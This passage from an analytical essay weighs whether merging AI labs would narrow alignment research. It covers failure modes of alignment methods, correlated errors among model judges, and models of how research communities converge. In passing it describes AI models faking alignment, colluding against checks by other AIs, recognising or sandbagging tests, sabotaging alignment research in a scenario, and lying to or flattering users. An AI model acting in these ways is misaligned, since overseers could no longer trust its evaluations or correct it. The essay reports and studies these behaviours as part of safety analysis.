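- Models become deceptively aligned early in training, meaning that they pretend to share human goals so that people will deploy them or make them more capable.
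- AI systems collude to defeat a method that relies on some of them to check others.
- Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehavior, known as emergent misalignment. Researchers first saw this in models that they had fine-tuned to write insecure code.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways, for instance by learning to be honest only in situations that resemble the training.

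In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai count the condition as a failure mode of the method. Representation engineering is their name for reading and steering a model's activations.

| Method | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard judging | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
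| Constitutional training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLHF, constitutional training and weak-to-strong training are cheap, and they share nearly all their failure modes. The only exception is collusion between the model and an AI evaluator, which can't happen in RLHF because the feedback comes directly from people. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the methods' shared reliance on the standard training process and a reliable judge.

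A jump in capability could cause slightly different problems for each of the three methods. In RLHF, people may be unable to judge a much more capable system's claims. Dung and Mai know of no demonstration that constitutional training works when the evaluator is much weaker than the model it grades. Weak-to-strong training is meant to handle such a gap. In the 2023 experiments, it worked better when researchers encouraged the strong model to rely on its own predictions, and when they moved from weak to strong models in stages. If one generation of models is far ahead of the last, there may be no suitable intermediate supervisor for those stages.

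Iterated amplification avoids many of these problems because a person guides every new ability by deciding how to split the task. But someone would have to do this for every task, which would take a great deal of work, and some tasks may eventually be too complex for people to split.

Scientist AI avoids them by having no goals of its own. Its world model would propose theories, and its inference engine would use them to work out answers and how uncertain those answers are. Under the long-term plan, developers would train both parts from scratch. A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for systems that do pursue goals. But Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than conventional models for the foreseeable future, and they doubt that a private lab in a race would accept that disadvantage.

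Dung and Mai's most practical suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering. According to their table, at least one of the two should cope with each condition except bad generalization. This assumes the conditions occur one at a time. A model that was both deceptive and willing to collude could defeat representation engineering by hiding its aims from the researchers reading its activations, and defeat debate by cooperating with its opponent. Dung and Mai also know of no frontier model trained with debate.

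Their text contradicts their table in several places. The table lists bad generalization as a failure mode of representation engineering, and they call it a key one in their analysis of the method, but they later write that early deception is the method's only failure mode. The table shows neither deception nor collusion as a failure mode of iterated amplification, but they write in the text that AI systems working on different subtasks may be prone to both. They also later name debate and Scientist AI as the only methods that early deception might not defeat, so the table is probably wrong about deception in iterated amplification. For Scientist AI, they mark capability jumps as unclear in the table but call them a failure mode in the text.

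These discrepancies affect Dung and Mai's conclusion that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four, more than representation engineering has. The discrepancies don't affect the finding that the three cheap methods overlap.

Dung and Mai based all the ratings on judgment, not measurement, and they call their analysis exploratory. They left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which the labs now depend on heavily. A "yes" in the table means only that the method has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so methods that share a failure mode won't necessarily all fail when the condition arises. For the same reason, the table doesn't give a value of c.

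Experiments sometimes reveal unexpected overlap between methods. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) mentions unlearning, which is training a model to lose dangerous knowledge. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse dangerous requests, but later work found that the two had much the same effect on how a model functions.

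### Do different labs' models make the same mistakes?

Dung and Mai knew of no earlier study devoted to shared failures among alignment methods. There is much more evidence on shared mistakes among language models, but it is only indirect evidence about alignment, since a model can get a chemistry question wrong without being misaligned. Still, labs use models to grade and monitor other models, so a mistake that many models share could get past several layers of checking.

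Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The models actually agreed 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

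Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but after adjusting for accuracy and other features, the difference was only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. In one odd case, a model from Google and one from a smaller company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell which models are really separate.

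Goel and colleagues used a different measure. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. The basic version of the measure compares this expected figure with the observed one:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. Goel and colleagues refined κ to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They applied it to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, comparing each model with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models fine-tuned to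 follow instructions.

Goel and colleagues also found that similarity can weaken an alignment method. In weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, the strong model improved more when its mistakes were less like its supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the accuracy gap between the two models. In another experiment, nine models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Using another company's model as the judge therefore does not remove this bias if the two models make similar mistakes.

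A follow-up with current models found even less independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt, much as an evaluator does in constitutional training. On 400 examples, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges with a standard formula, in which n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation:

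n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The three judges provide about as much evidence as 1.41 independent judges. On 300 examples from a safety dataset, where they were right only 71% of the time, the figure was 1.37. As n grows, the figure approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.56, even a hundred such models would be worth fewer than 1.8 independent ones. The formula measures how much evidence the votes contain, but Hossain and colleagues caution that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

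Company boundaries again made little difference. In a wider comparison of six frontier judges, errors correlated at 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was only 0.07, so adding five small models to the six frontier judges doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate, and a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

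Forecasting experiments also suggest that different AI models tend to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities. Estimates from different models correlated at 0.59, so 30 such estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

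Models look more different on some other tasks. *KWBench* (2026) tests whether a model notices an important problem in professional work without being prompted to look for it. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 47, but only 26 tasks were passed by both. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports mixed results. Claude's errors and Gemini's were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, while the errors of eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90.

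How often models all fail together also depends on the form of the question. Chen gave 330 math problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 problems, or about 5%. That is two and a half times what a standard statistical model predicts from the correlations between pairs of models. Of 130 multiple-choice science questions, none was missed by all 52 models with complete results. But when Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for free responses, every model failed on 10. With many models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess right, so multiple-choice tests can hide a shared blind spot. Chen's counts are small, but the free-response results are probably the better guide for alignment, where the problems that matter are mostly open-ended.

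### What a merger would subtract

There are fewer independent bets than labs. If the labs' alignment methods were about as correlated as the judgments of GPT, Claude and Grok, merging three labs into one would lose the equivalent of 0.4 of an independent bet, rather than the two it would lose if the methods were fully independent. There is no direct evidence that the methods are that correlated, but the labs work on similar problems with similar designs, and Dung and Mai's analysis also suggests that their cheapest methods would fail under many of the same conditions.

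In the model with c at 0.3, going from four methods to two raises the chance that everything fails from 0.30 to 0.36, and going from two to one raises it to 0.50. So a merged project that kept two methods would lose much less than a project that kept one, and it would do better still if one of the two could work in conditions where the other fails.

The number of model lineages probably matters more than the number of companies. On Helm, two Llama models from Meta, one built on the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with an average of 60%. With the small models that estimated quantities, repeated estimates from a single model correlated at 0.91, so 30 of them would be worth only 1.1 independent estimates instead of 1.65. A merger that put every team under one owner but kept their separate models might change these figures very little, but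 moving all the teams onto one model would remove most of whatever independence they had.

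## Does one success save the rest, or does one failure undo them?

A failed line of research usually wastes money and time. If four teams spend two years on alignment methods that don't work and a fifth finds one that does, everyone can use the fifth team's method. A failed AI system could do far more harm. Even if four companies build powerful systems that do what people intend, a fifth company's system that doesn't could still cause a catastrophe. So variety in research can increase safety, while variety in the systems companies build can decrease it, and a merger could reduce both kinds of variety.

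The economist Jack Hirshleifer named these two kinds of problem in 1983. In a best-shot problem, the best effort determines the outcome. If several anti-missile batteries fire at a missile heading for a city, the city is safe if any of them hits it. In a weakest-link problem, the worst effort determines the outcome. If each resident of a low-lying island builds the dike along their own land, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are.

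The search for an alignment method is a best-shot problem, at least if people can recognize a good method once they have it. It is harder to say whether building AGI is a weakest-link problem. Davidson and Hadshar left this question out of their post on centralizing because they thought it would overcomplicate things, but they debated it in the comments.

### The urn argument

Aaron Scher, a commenter who writes about AI governance, compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. He adapts the image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it for inventions in general, some of which might destroy any civilization that makes them. Better alignment research increases the proportion of aligned balls, but at any given proportion, more projects mean more draws and a greater chance that at least one ball is misaligned. If each draw carries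 a 5% risk, five independent draws have a 23% chance of producing at least one misaligned system.

This worry is separate from racing. Racing developers may neglect safety, which increases the proportion of misaligned balls, and may keep drawing for fear of losing to a competitor. Scher thinks additional projects are dangerous even if nobody hurries, because no one can decide that there have been enough draws. He also distinguishes his argument from the unilateralist's curse, in which several people disagree about whether an action is wise and the most optimistic one goes ahead. The urn would be dangerous even if every developer had the same accurate view of the risk, because they would still be repeating the gamble.

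Extra draws would matter much less if aligned systems could protect people from misaligned ones. Scher doubts they could, because he thinks destroying or taking control of humanity is easier than protecting it. People die easily, and an AI system might gain control by threatening a fairly small number of them. Terrorists often succeed, and assassins have killed about 8% of American presidents. He admits killing everyone with current technology would be hard, and that some defenses would work. But most of the defenses he can think of, such as restricting who can use advanced computing power, already resemble centralization. If one developer builds an aligned system and another builds a misaligned one three months later, he doesn't expect the head start to help much.

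In a separate comment, Scher predicts that superintelligent systems would produce about a century of technology in five years, including many very lethal inventions. The aligned systems would have to be ready for every one of them, because an attacker needs only one to succeed. If they had a 90% chance of stopping each, and the chances were independent, they would stop all of five inventions 59% of the time and all of ten only 35% of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, since a system that can defend against one engineered disease is likely to be good at defending against another, but the defenders would still have to succeed every time.

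Scher wants a controlled process in which people inspect each system carefully before building another. They would use any aligned system they obtained for alignment research, and would not draw again until they were confident about the next ball. This process limits the number of powerful systems, not the number of alignment methods. Ten teams could test ten methods on models too weak to cause a catastrophe without drawing from the urn, while a merged project that trained ten generations of very powerful models would draw ten times. A model might count as a draw even if it is never released. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-4 sabotages alignment research while it is still inside the company.

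Scher makes a similar argument about theft, using made-up numbers. Suppose a foreign government has a 50% chance of stealing the weights of a single national project. If it divides its effort among three companies instead, its chance against each might fall to 33%, but its chance of succeeding at least once would be 70%. Another commenter doubted that several projects could be nearly as secure as one. Hadshar answered that security only has to be good enough, and she thought the government could probably bring between two and five projects up to a high standard. She added that a national project might be much larger than the companies it replaced, which would give spies more people to recruit.

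### What one good lab could do

Hadshar accepted that the urn argument was important but made two objections. First, more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, so it isn't obvious that going from one project to two or three makes things worse. Second, she was more worried about a misaligned system with no rivals than about one, or even several, in a world that also had powerful aligned systems. If a merged project failed to align its system, there might be no aligned system of similar strength to oppose it.

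Davidson went further. People who say that one bad apple spoils the bunch, he argued, should also consider that "one good apple saves the bunch". He listed three things that a single responsible lab could do to change the situation for everyone:

- It could find an alignment method that works for much more capable systems, and share it.
- It could produce convincing experimental evidence that standard training leads to AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes.
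- It could work out safe development practices that are also commercially viable, and share those.

Scher estimated the chance that each of the three would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe if it happened: 75% for the shared method, 30% for the evidence and 20% for the practices. So he accepts that one success could help everyone, but he is much less confident than Davidson about two of the three routes.

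Davidson and Scher disagreed most about evidence of misaligned power-seeking. When they wrote in late 2024, Davidson thought there was basically no empirical evidence that it arises by default. He expected that if one lab found strong evidence, engineers, executives and regulators everywhere would change their attitudes, and researchers could study the conditions that cause such behavior. He thought this discovery would be meaningfully less likely if the government chose one of the top five labs at random and closed the others. Scher expected any such evidence to be murky and controversial. If it did persuade the government to stop other companies from building more capable models, he would call that centralization too.

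This is partly a disagreement about what counts as centralized. Davidson calls development centralized only if a single project does all the pretraining. A government that approves or blocks each large training run could limit how many runs take place while several companies kept their own models and researchers. In November, Anthropic's chief executive suggested powers of this kind, to block both training and releases. Scher thinks such rules would probably go poorly, and that if they worked they would amount to a central decision about who can train what. But the distinction matters a great deal for alignment research, because a regulator can refuse a training run without taking over the team that proposed it.

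### Five developers or one

Davidson also expected the world to be safer with five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than with one project that has a two-in-five chance of solving it. His example fixes the number of projects that succeed, but in practice nobody would know that number beforehand. The following illustration, with invented numbers, lets the number of successes vary.

Suppose five developers work independently, and each has a 0.4 chance of building an aligned system. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92. The chance that all five succeed is 0.4⁵, or about 0.01. Five developers would therefore be far better than one merged project with a 0.4 chance if one success were enough (a pure best-shot problem), but far worse if every developer had to succeed (a pure weakest-link problem).

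In most cases some developers succeed and others fail. Let s be the chance that such a mixed outcome ends well, perhaps because the aligned systems contain the misaligned ones. Assume that things go well if all five succeed and badly if none does. Then

P(good outcome with five developers) = 0.01 + 0.91 × s

This is above 0.4 only if s is above about 0.43. If pooling staff and computing power raised the merged project's chance of success to 0.6, s would have to be above about 0.65. Davidson's preference for five projects therefore depends on mixed outcomes ending well fairly often, and Scher's urn argument is a reason to think they would not.

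The answer also depends on how hard alignment is. If each developer and the merged project have a 0.9 chance of success instead of 0.4, five developers are better only if s is greater than 0.76. Extra developers mostly add opportunities for failure when success is likely, and opportunities for success when it is unlikely. Someone who is optimistic about alignment therefore has less reason to want five separate attempts, unless they are also optimistic about containing a failure.

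Shared failures also make separate developers less valuable. In the previous section's model, a single condition can make every method fail. If that condition has a 0.3 chance of holding, and each developer's overall chance of success is still 0.4, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds falls from 0.92 to 0.69. Five developers are then better than a merged project with a 0.4 chance of success only if s exceeds 0.55. If the merged project's chance is 0.6, s must exceed 0.86.

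### Can anyone tell which attempt worked?

The value of having several alignment methods depends on how well a test can distinguish an aligned system from a misaligned one that pretends to be aligned. The two may look the same, whereas when several air-defense batteries fire at a missile, everyone can see whether one has hit it.

The table compares three arrangements, assuming a test that passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. As before, there are five independent methods, each with a 0.4 chance of working. In the first row, five separate developers each release their system if it passes. In the other two rows, a merged project tries its methods one at a time and releases the first system that passes.

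| Arrangement | Releases at least one aligned system | Releases at least one misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, one method each | 89% | 27% |
| Merged project with five methods | 80% | 13% |
| Merged project with one method | 36% | 6% |

The merged project with five methods is nearly as likely as the separate developers to release an aligned system, and half as likely to release a misaligned one. More than half the time, the merged project with one method releases nothing, because its only system has failed the test. In this example, most of the benefit of variety comes from having five methods, and a merged project could keep that benefit by keeping all five. The example assumes that the project has time to try them in turn and that a system can do no harm during testing.

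A worse test makes the methods less useful. If the test passed half of all misaligned systems, the merged project with five methods would release a misaligned system 45% of the time. If the test passed every system, the project would release whatever it tried first, and the other four methods would make no difference.

Real tests have known weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often recognize when it was being tested, and GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being noticed. A system that can fool one developer's test could probably fool another's if both tests work the same way. But separate developers have some reason to invent different tests and try them on each other's models, and a merged project might not.

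Even a lab that succeeded might struggle to convince anyone. Scher expected that the technical argument that one family of systems is aligned and another misaligned would be so complicated that fewer than 500 people could check it, and perhaps nobody could. Davidson answered that this is common with safety arguments in other fields, where a few experts check the details and everyone else defers to them or to a regulator. He also suggested that a lab with an aligned AGI could use it to gather evidence about whether other labs' systems were aligned.

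### Would rivals use the solution?

One lab's success protects everyone only if other labs adopt its method before they build something dangerous. Scher observed in 2024 that sharing an alignment method could mean handing valuable intellectual property to competitors, and that companies had shared little of the safety research relevant to their products. They had mostly published work without direct applications, such as interpretability. Davidson thought that sharing would fit many companies' stated missions but conceded that they might not share.

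How widely a method spreads probably depends on how much capability labs lose by using it. Labs that took up RLHF or sparse autoencoders did not have to accept weaker models. The solution in *AI 2027* requires a much larger sacrifice, because Safer-1 speeds up AI research far less than Agent-4 does. A rival with its own equivalent of Agent-4 would have strong reasons not to switch, and in the story the government closes the rivals instead of asking them to. If the alignment method that works makes models much less capable, the case for some central authority is stronger, though a law requiring every developer to use the method might do as well as a merger.

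Davidson hoped that customers would also put pressure on companies. A lab that could prove its system was aligned would have an advantage, because people would not want to rely on one that might turn on them. Scher compared this to companies advertising their environmental and social records, which only slightly changes what customers buy. Davidson thought the comparison was wrong, since customers benefit personally from an aligned AI system but not from a supplier's good environmental record.

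Another commenter returned to this question in 2025, after several companies had released models that blatantly lied to users. Many people, including the commenter, had switched to these models anyway because they were more capable. OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, so companies did seem to respond to some complaints about flaws that people could see. But a system that was only pretending to be aligned would behave well in everyday use, so customers would have nothing to complain about. Someone else in the discussion thought customers might still worry if researchers had caught similar systems carrying out harmful plans in the laboratory.

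### Does racing make each attempt worse?

The five-developer example gave each developer the same 0.4 chance of success as the merged project. But competition could reduce each developer's chance by leaving less time for safety work. If it halved that chance to 0.2, the chance that at least one of the five succeeded would fall to 0.67. Five developers would then be better than the merged project only if s were greater than 0.59. If the merged project's chance were 0.6 instead of 0.4, s would have to exceed 0.89.

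Davidson and Hadshar thought that competition might also set off a race to the top on safety, but Scher had seen no sign of one in the previous year. Companies had felt some pressure to publish policies on when they would pause or add safeguards, though he considered the policies weak, and some developers had none. None of them had a measurement of how much racing lowers the chance of success. A merged American project might also rush to stay ahead of China, which could lower its own chance of success.

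### Stronger systems and the best number of projects

Davidson thought that at the capability levels of late 2024, and for the next few years, the benefits of one success outweighed the dangers of one failure "by a large margin". But he allowed that this could easily reverse once AI systems are superhuman and can design world-ending weapons. In the example's terms, he expects s to be high now and to fall later.

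The timing of a merger therefore matters. An early merger would reduce the number of separate research efforts while failed systems were still fairly harmless and researchers had the most to learn from them. A merger after s had fallen would lose less, provided researchers had already made most of the discoveries that depended on variety. But nobody can observe s directly, and the first clear sign that it had fallen might be a disaster.

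The later discussion in 2025 included a reply, apparently from Davidson, to a question about whether his views had changed. He still thought that two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six. He had become more worried about racing and had less faith in consumer pressure, though he doubted that a typical government-led project would be much better in that respect.

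A small change to the example shows how this could be true. So far s has been the same for every mixed outcome, but four misaligned systems are presumably harder to contain than one. Suppose instead that, as long as at least one project succeeds, each failed system is contained with probability t, independently of the others. If each of n projects succeeds with probability p,

P(good outcome) = (p + (1 − p) × t)ⁿ − ((1 − p) × t)ⁿ

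The first term is the chance that every project either succeeds or builds a system that someone could contain. The second subtracts the cases in which no project succeeds. The table gives the results when p is 0.4.

| Chance of containing each failed system (t) | 1 project | 2 projects | 3 projects | 5 projects | 6 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
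| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

When t is below 0.5, one project is best. When t is 0.7, two projects are better than one and one is better than six, which fits Davidson's estimate. When t is 0.9, five or six projects are much better than one. The second project helps a lot because it provides another chance if the first one fails. Later projects add less, since someone has probably succeeded already, but each can still build a system that somebody has to contain.

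The table counts projects that build powerful systems, each with one alignment method. If two such projects each developed several methods and chose well among them, their chances of success could be higher than 0.4. Going from six companies to two might then improve safety, even if going from six methods to two would not.

### Is it lucky that the labs are so alike?

An argument related to the urn is that we are lucky the labs are so similar. They use much the same kind of neural network, training data and training goal, and sell much the same product. If four labs build the same thing, a catastrophe happens only if that thing is dangerous enough, but if they build four different things, any of the four could cause one. On this view, people should worry more about a lab whose research differs from everyone else's, even if it is behind, because it adds a risk that the others don't already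 pose. Secrecy is a risk too, since labs that don't publish are more likely to develop in different directions.

Suppose each design has a 10% chance of being catastrophically misaligned. If the design alone determines the outcome, four labs sharing one design have a 10% chance of producing a misaligned system, while four labs with independent designs have a 34% chance of producing at least one. But if the shared design is misaligned, no lab has an aligned system to help with the problem. With independent designs, all four would be misaligned in only 1 in 10,000 cases. Sharing a design is therefore safer unless people and aligned systems can contain the failures at least 71% of the time when only some of the designs are misaligned.

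Correlated failure can be a danger, as the previous section argued, or a protection, depending on whether alignment methods or AI systems fail together. Several alignment methods applied to one system protect people as long as one of them works, so it is bad if the methods fail together. But when there are several powerful systems, any one that is misaligned can endanger people, so it may be better if the systems fail together than separately. The safest combination would then be many different alignment methods applied to a few similar systems.

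Using similar networks also helps researchers. Interpretability would be much harder if every lab used a different kind of network, because a tool that worked on one might be useless on another. Similar networks also make it easier for labs to adopt a solution that one of them finds, so it's more likely that one success could save the rest. OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra weakens this advantage, at least until other labs copy it.

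None of this gives much reason to merge the labs, whose models already share a basic design without a common owner. The argument is right that some of the differences a merger would remove could cause separate failures, but those differences also give researchers something to compare. If one lab's model lies to its users and another's does not, researchers can look for the cause in the differences between the two labs' training.

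## How could a merger narrow what researchers try?

A merger could end work on an alignment method without anyone judging the method bad. The researchers using it might lose the model they had been studying, or get a new manager who prefers another team's approach. Separate companies drop methods for similar reasons, so the effect of a merger here depends on how much it would add to these losses.

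### One model to work on

Training a frontier model is so expensive that a merged project would probably build one flagship model at a time. Alignment researchers would have to work with that model's design. Developers can add RLHF, constitutional training and most kinds of monitoring to almost any pretrained model, so those methods would survive. Scientist AI and iterated amplification probably would not survive, because they need a different training process. If the project's only large training run followed the standard process, researchers could at best try these two methods on small models, and success there might not persuade anyone to change the next large run.

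The design of the merged project's flagship model could also weaken chain-of-thought monitoring, which works today. If OpenAI keeps using looped transformers and Anthropic does not adopt them, people at Anthropic can keep studying a frontier model that does more of its reasoning in text. A merged project would have to choose one design, and if it chose looped transformers for their performance, chain-of-thought monitors might have much less to read.

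Interpretability teams would mostly lose time. They train probes and sparse autoencoders on the activations of a particular model, so if a merger moved them to a different model, they would have to train new ones and check whether their old findings still held. They already have to do this whenever their company replaces a model.

The labs already use similar basic designs, so the larger loss from a merger might be the chance that one lab later tries a different one, as OpenAI did when it changed its network for Astra.

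### One set of priorities

Research directors must decide which methods get staff and computing power long before the evidence is clear. With three labs, an unusual method needs the support of only one director. Suppose each director has a 0.3 chance of backing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. In a merged project with one director, it is 0.3. If all three directors instead decide by majority vote, the chance falls to about 0.22, because the method needs two supporters.

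A merger would only slightly lower a popular method's chance of being funded. If each director has a 0.9 chance of backing it, the chance that it gets funded is 0.999 with three labs, 0.90 with one director and 0.97 if the directors vote. So a merger most reduces the chances of unusual methods, which may be the most valuable to add if the popular methods tend to fail together. Real directors have read the same papers and sometimes worked in the same teams, so their choices are less independent than in this example, and a merger would lower the chances of funding by less.

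The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, describe a similar problem in teams of AI agents. If all the agents belong to one hierarchy, a cautious manager may suppress a strange idea before anyone develops it. Separate groups can pursue such ideas, and when they fail, as they usually do, the other groups aren't set back. This conceptual argument draws on research about human groups, and the paper reports no experiment with AI systems.

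Teams with overlapping work would be obvious candidates for cuts. A new director who found three groups training sparse autoencoders could move two of them to other problems, which would be sensible if all three were likely to learn the same thing. But Anthropic and DeepMind reached different conclusions about when sparse autoencoders were useful, and a director looking at a list of topics beforehand would have thought their work was simply duplicated.

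### Fewer papers and fewer critics

Aschenbrenner expects a national project to work at a secure site. The core staff there could probably publish very little about their best models, and they might struggle to describe an alignment method without revealing how the project trains those models.

Outside researchers depend on what the companies publish, as those who tested sparse autoencoders did. They also need models whose internals they can inspect, such as Gemma 2. If the project stopped releasing papers and models, these researchers would be left with old ideas and systems, and the project would lose their criticism.

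A government could impose secrecy without a merger by classifying the research of separate companies. For outsiders, the result would be much the same as a single secret project.

Forethought says companies publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals. A merged project would lose this incentive too. It is hard to say how much of the present variety depends on it. If Delaney and colleagues are right that Anthropic's history and values explain its interpretability work better than commercial incentives do, some of that work might continue without rivals.

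Public criticism may be easier to lose. In a merged project, Marks and the DeepMind team might have had their argument about sparse autoencoders in a private meeting, and researchers elsewhere would have heard neither side.

### Dropping a good method too soon

Bad luck can lead even a fair-minded director with no interest in secrecy to drop a good method. Suppose an alignment method succeeds in 60% of trials, and a team drops it if fewer than half of its own trials succeed. A team that runs ten trials has a 0.17 chance of dropping the method. If three separate teams each run ten trials, the chance that all three drop it is 0.17³, or about 0.005. If the three teams merge and pool their thirty trials, the chance that they drop it is about 0.10.

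The merged team judges the method better than any one of the separate teams because it has three times as much evidence. But it makes only one decision, so if it drops the method by mistake, work on it ends everywhere. The separate teams make more mistakes, and there is a 42% chance that at least one drops the method, but at least one other team almost always continues the work.

Separation keeps bad methods alive too. The table adds a method that succeeds in only 40% of trials, which a well-informed team would drop.

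| Arrangement | Every team drops the good method | At least one team keeps the bad method |
|---|---|---|
| One team with 10 trials | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Three separate teams with 10 trials each | 0.005 | 0.75 |
| One pooled team with 30 trials | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Three-quarters of the time, at least one of the separate teams will keep working on the bad method. That wastes money if the method stays in the laboratory, and could be dangerous if a company relies on it in a powerful system. The example also assumes that the trials are independent. If all thirty used one model with an unusual flaw, the merged team would have less evidence than it thought.

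Having different people judge the good method on different evidence protects it. Three independent companies would lose that protection if they shared every result immediately and followed the same rule, because they would all see the same thirty trials and would all keep the method or all drop it. Putting the teams under one owner is therefore not the cause of the problem here.

### Zollman's researchers

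The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), studied this effect using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. He begins with four medical researchers who can use an old treatment with a known success rate or a new one that might be better or worse. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each researcher uses the treatment that seems better, so only the last two try the new one.

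Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both researchers get discouraging results. Zollman assumes that a discouraging result has a 0.4 chance if the new treatment is better and a 0.6 chance if it is worse. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, each discouraging result multiplies the odds in favor of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. After both results, her odds are 0.86, a probability of 0.46.

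So she and the others give up on the new treatment. Nobody is collecting evidence about it anymore, and further work on the old treatment cannot reveal the mistake. The chance of two discouraging results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If she had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at about 0.56 and run another trial, which might have corrected the error.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. Each researcher starts with a random belief, uses the method that looks better, and sees only the results of the people they are linked to. Everyone then updates by Bayes' rule and chooses again. A simulation ends when everyone has abandoned the new method, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better. In the main simulations, the new method was always slightly better, succeeding 50.1% of the time compared with 50% for the old one.

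Zollman compared three networks, running each 10,000 times. In a cycle, each researcher is linked to two neighbors. A wheel adds one person linked to everyone. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. At every size he tried, the cycle found the better method most often and the complete network least often. However, the complete network was much faster. He also tested every possible network of three to six people, and the networks with fewer links were generally slower but more reliable.

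The difference comes from how unlucky results spread. After disappointing results, about four times as many people switched methods in a complete six-person network as in the most reliable one, which was sparser. When only one person still used the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round. In the sparser network, a few people kept trying the new method until better results came in, and those results then spread from neighbor to neighbor.

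A later version of the model lets each researcher consider a whole range of possible success rates. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that a group can preserve variety either by limiting what its members know about each other's results or by including people with extreme beliefs that are hard to shift. But if it does both, its members may never agree, even when one method is clearly better, so the variety has to be temporary to be useful. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* compares ways of preserving variety and also warns that they can delay agreement on successful theories.

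A project that absorbed all the labs' researchers would resemble Zollman's complete network, in which everyone sees everyone else's results. Today's labs are closer to three dense clusters with a few links between them, because colleagues share results daily but companies publish late and selectively. On this model, some of the secrecy that people hope a merger would end may be keeping researchers working on methods they would otherwise drop.

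Singer and Garzino Demo cite research on stomach ulcers as a real case of premature agreement. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as a cause, and research on the idea nearly stopped. A few dissenters kept it going, and by 1984 they had decisive evidence that bacteria were responsible. The case may not fit the model well, though. Most researchers seem to have given up on bacteria before 1954, so the spread of one misleading result may not explain the neglect.

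### When sharing does no harm

Zollman claimed that the cycle's advantage over the complete network would hold regardless of the gap between the two methods. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested this claim with at least 10,000 simulations for each of many combinations of settings. The advantage disappeared in most of those combinations.

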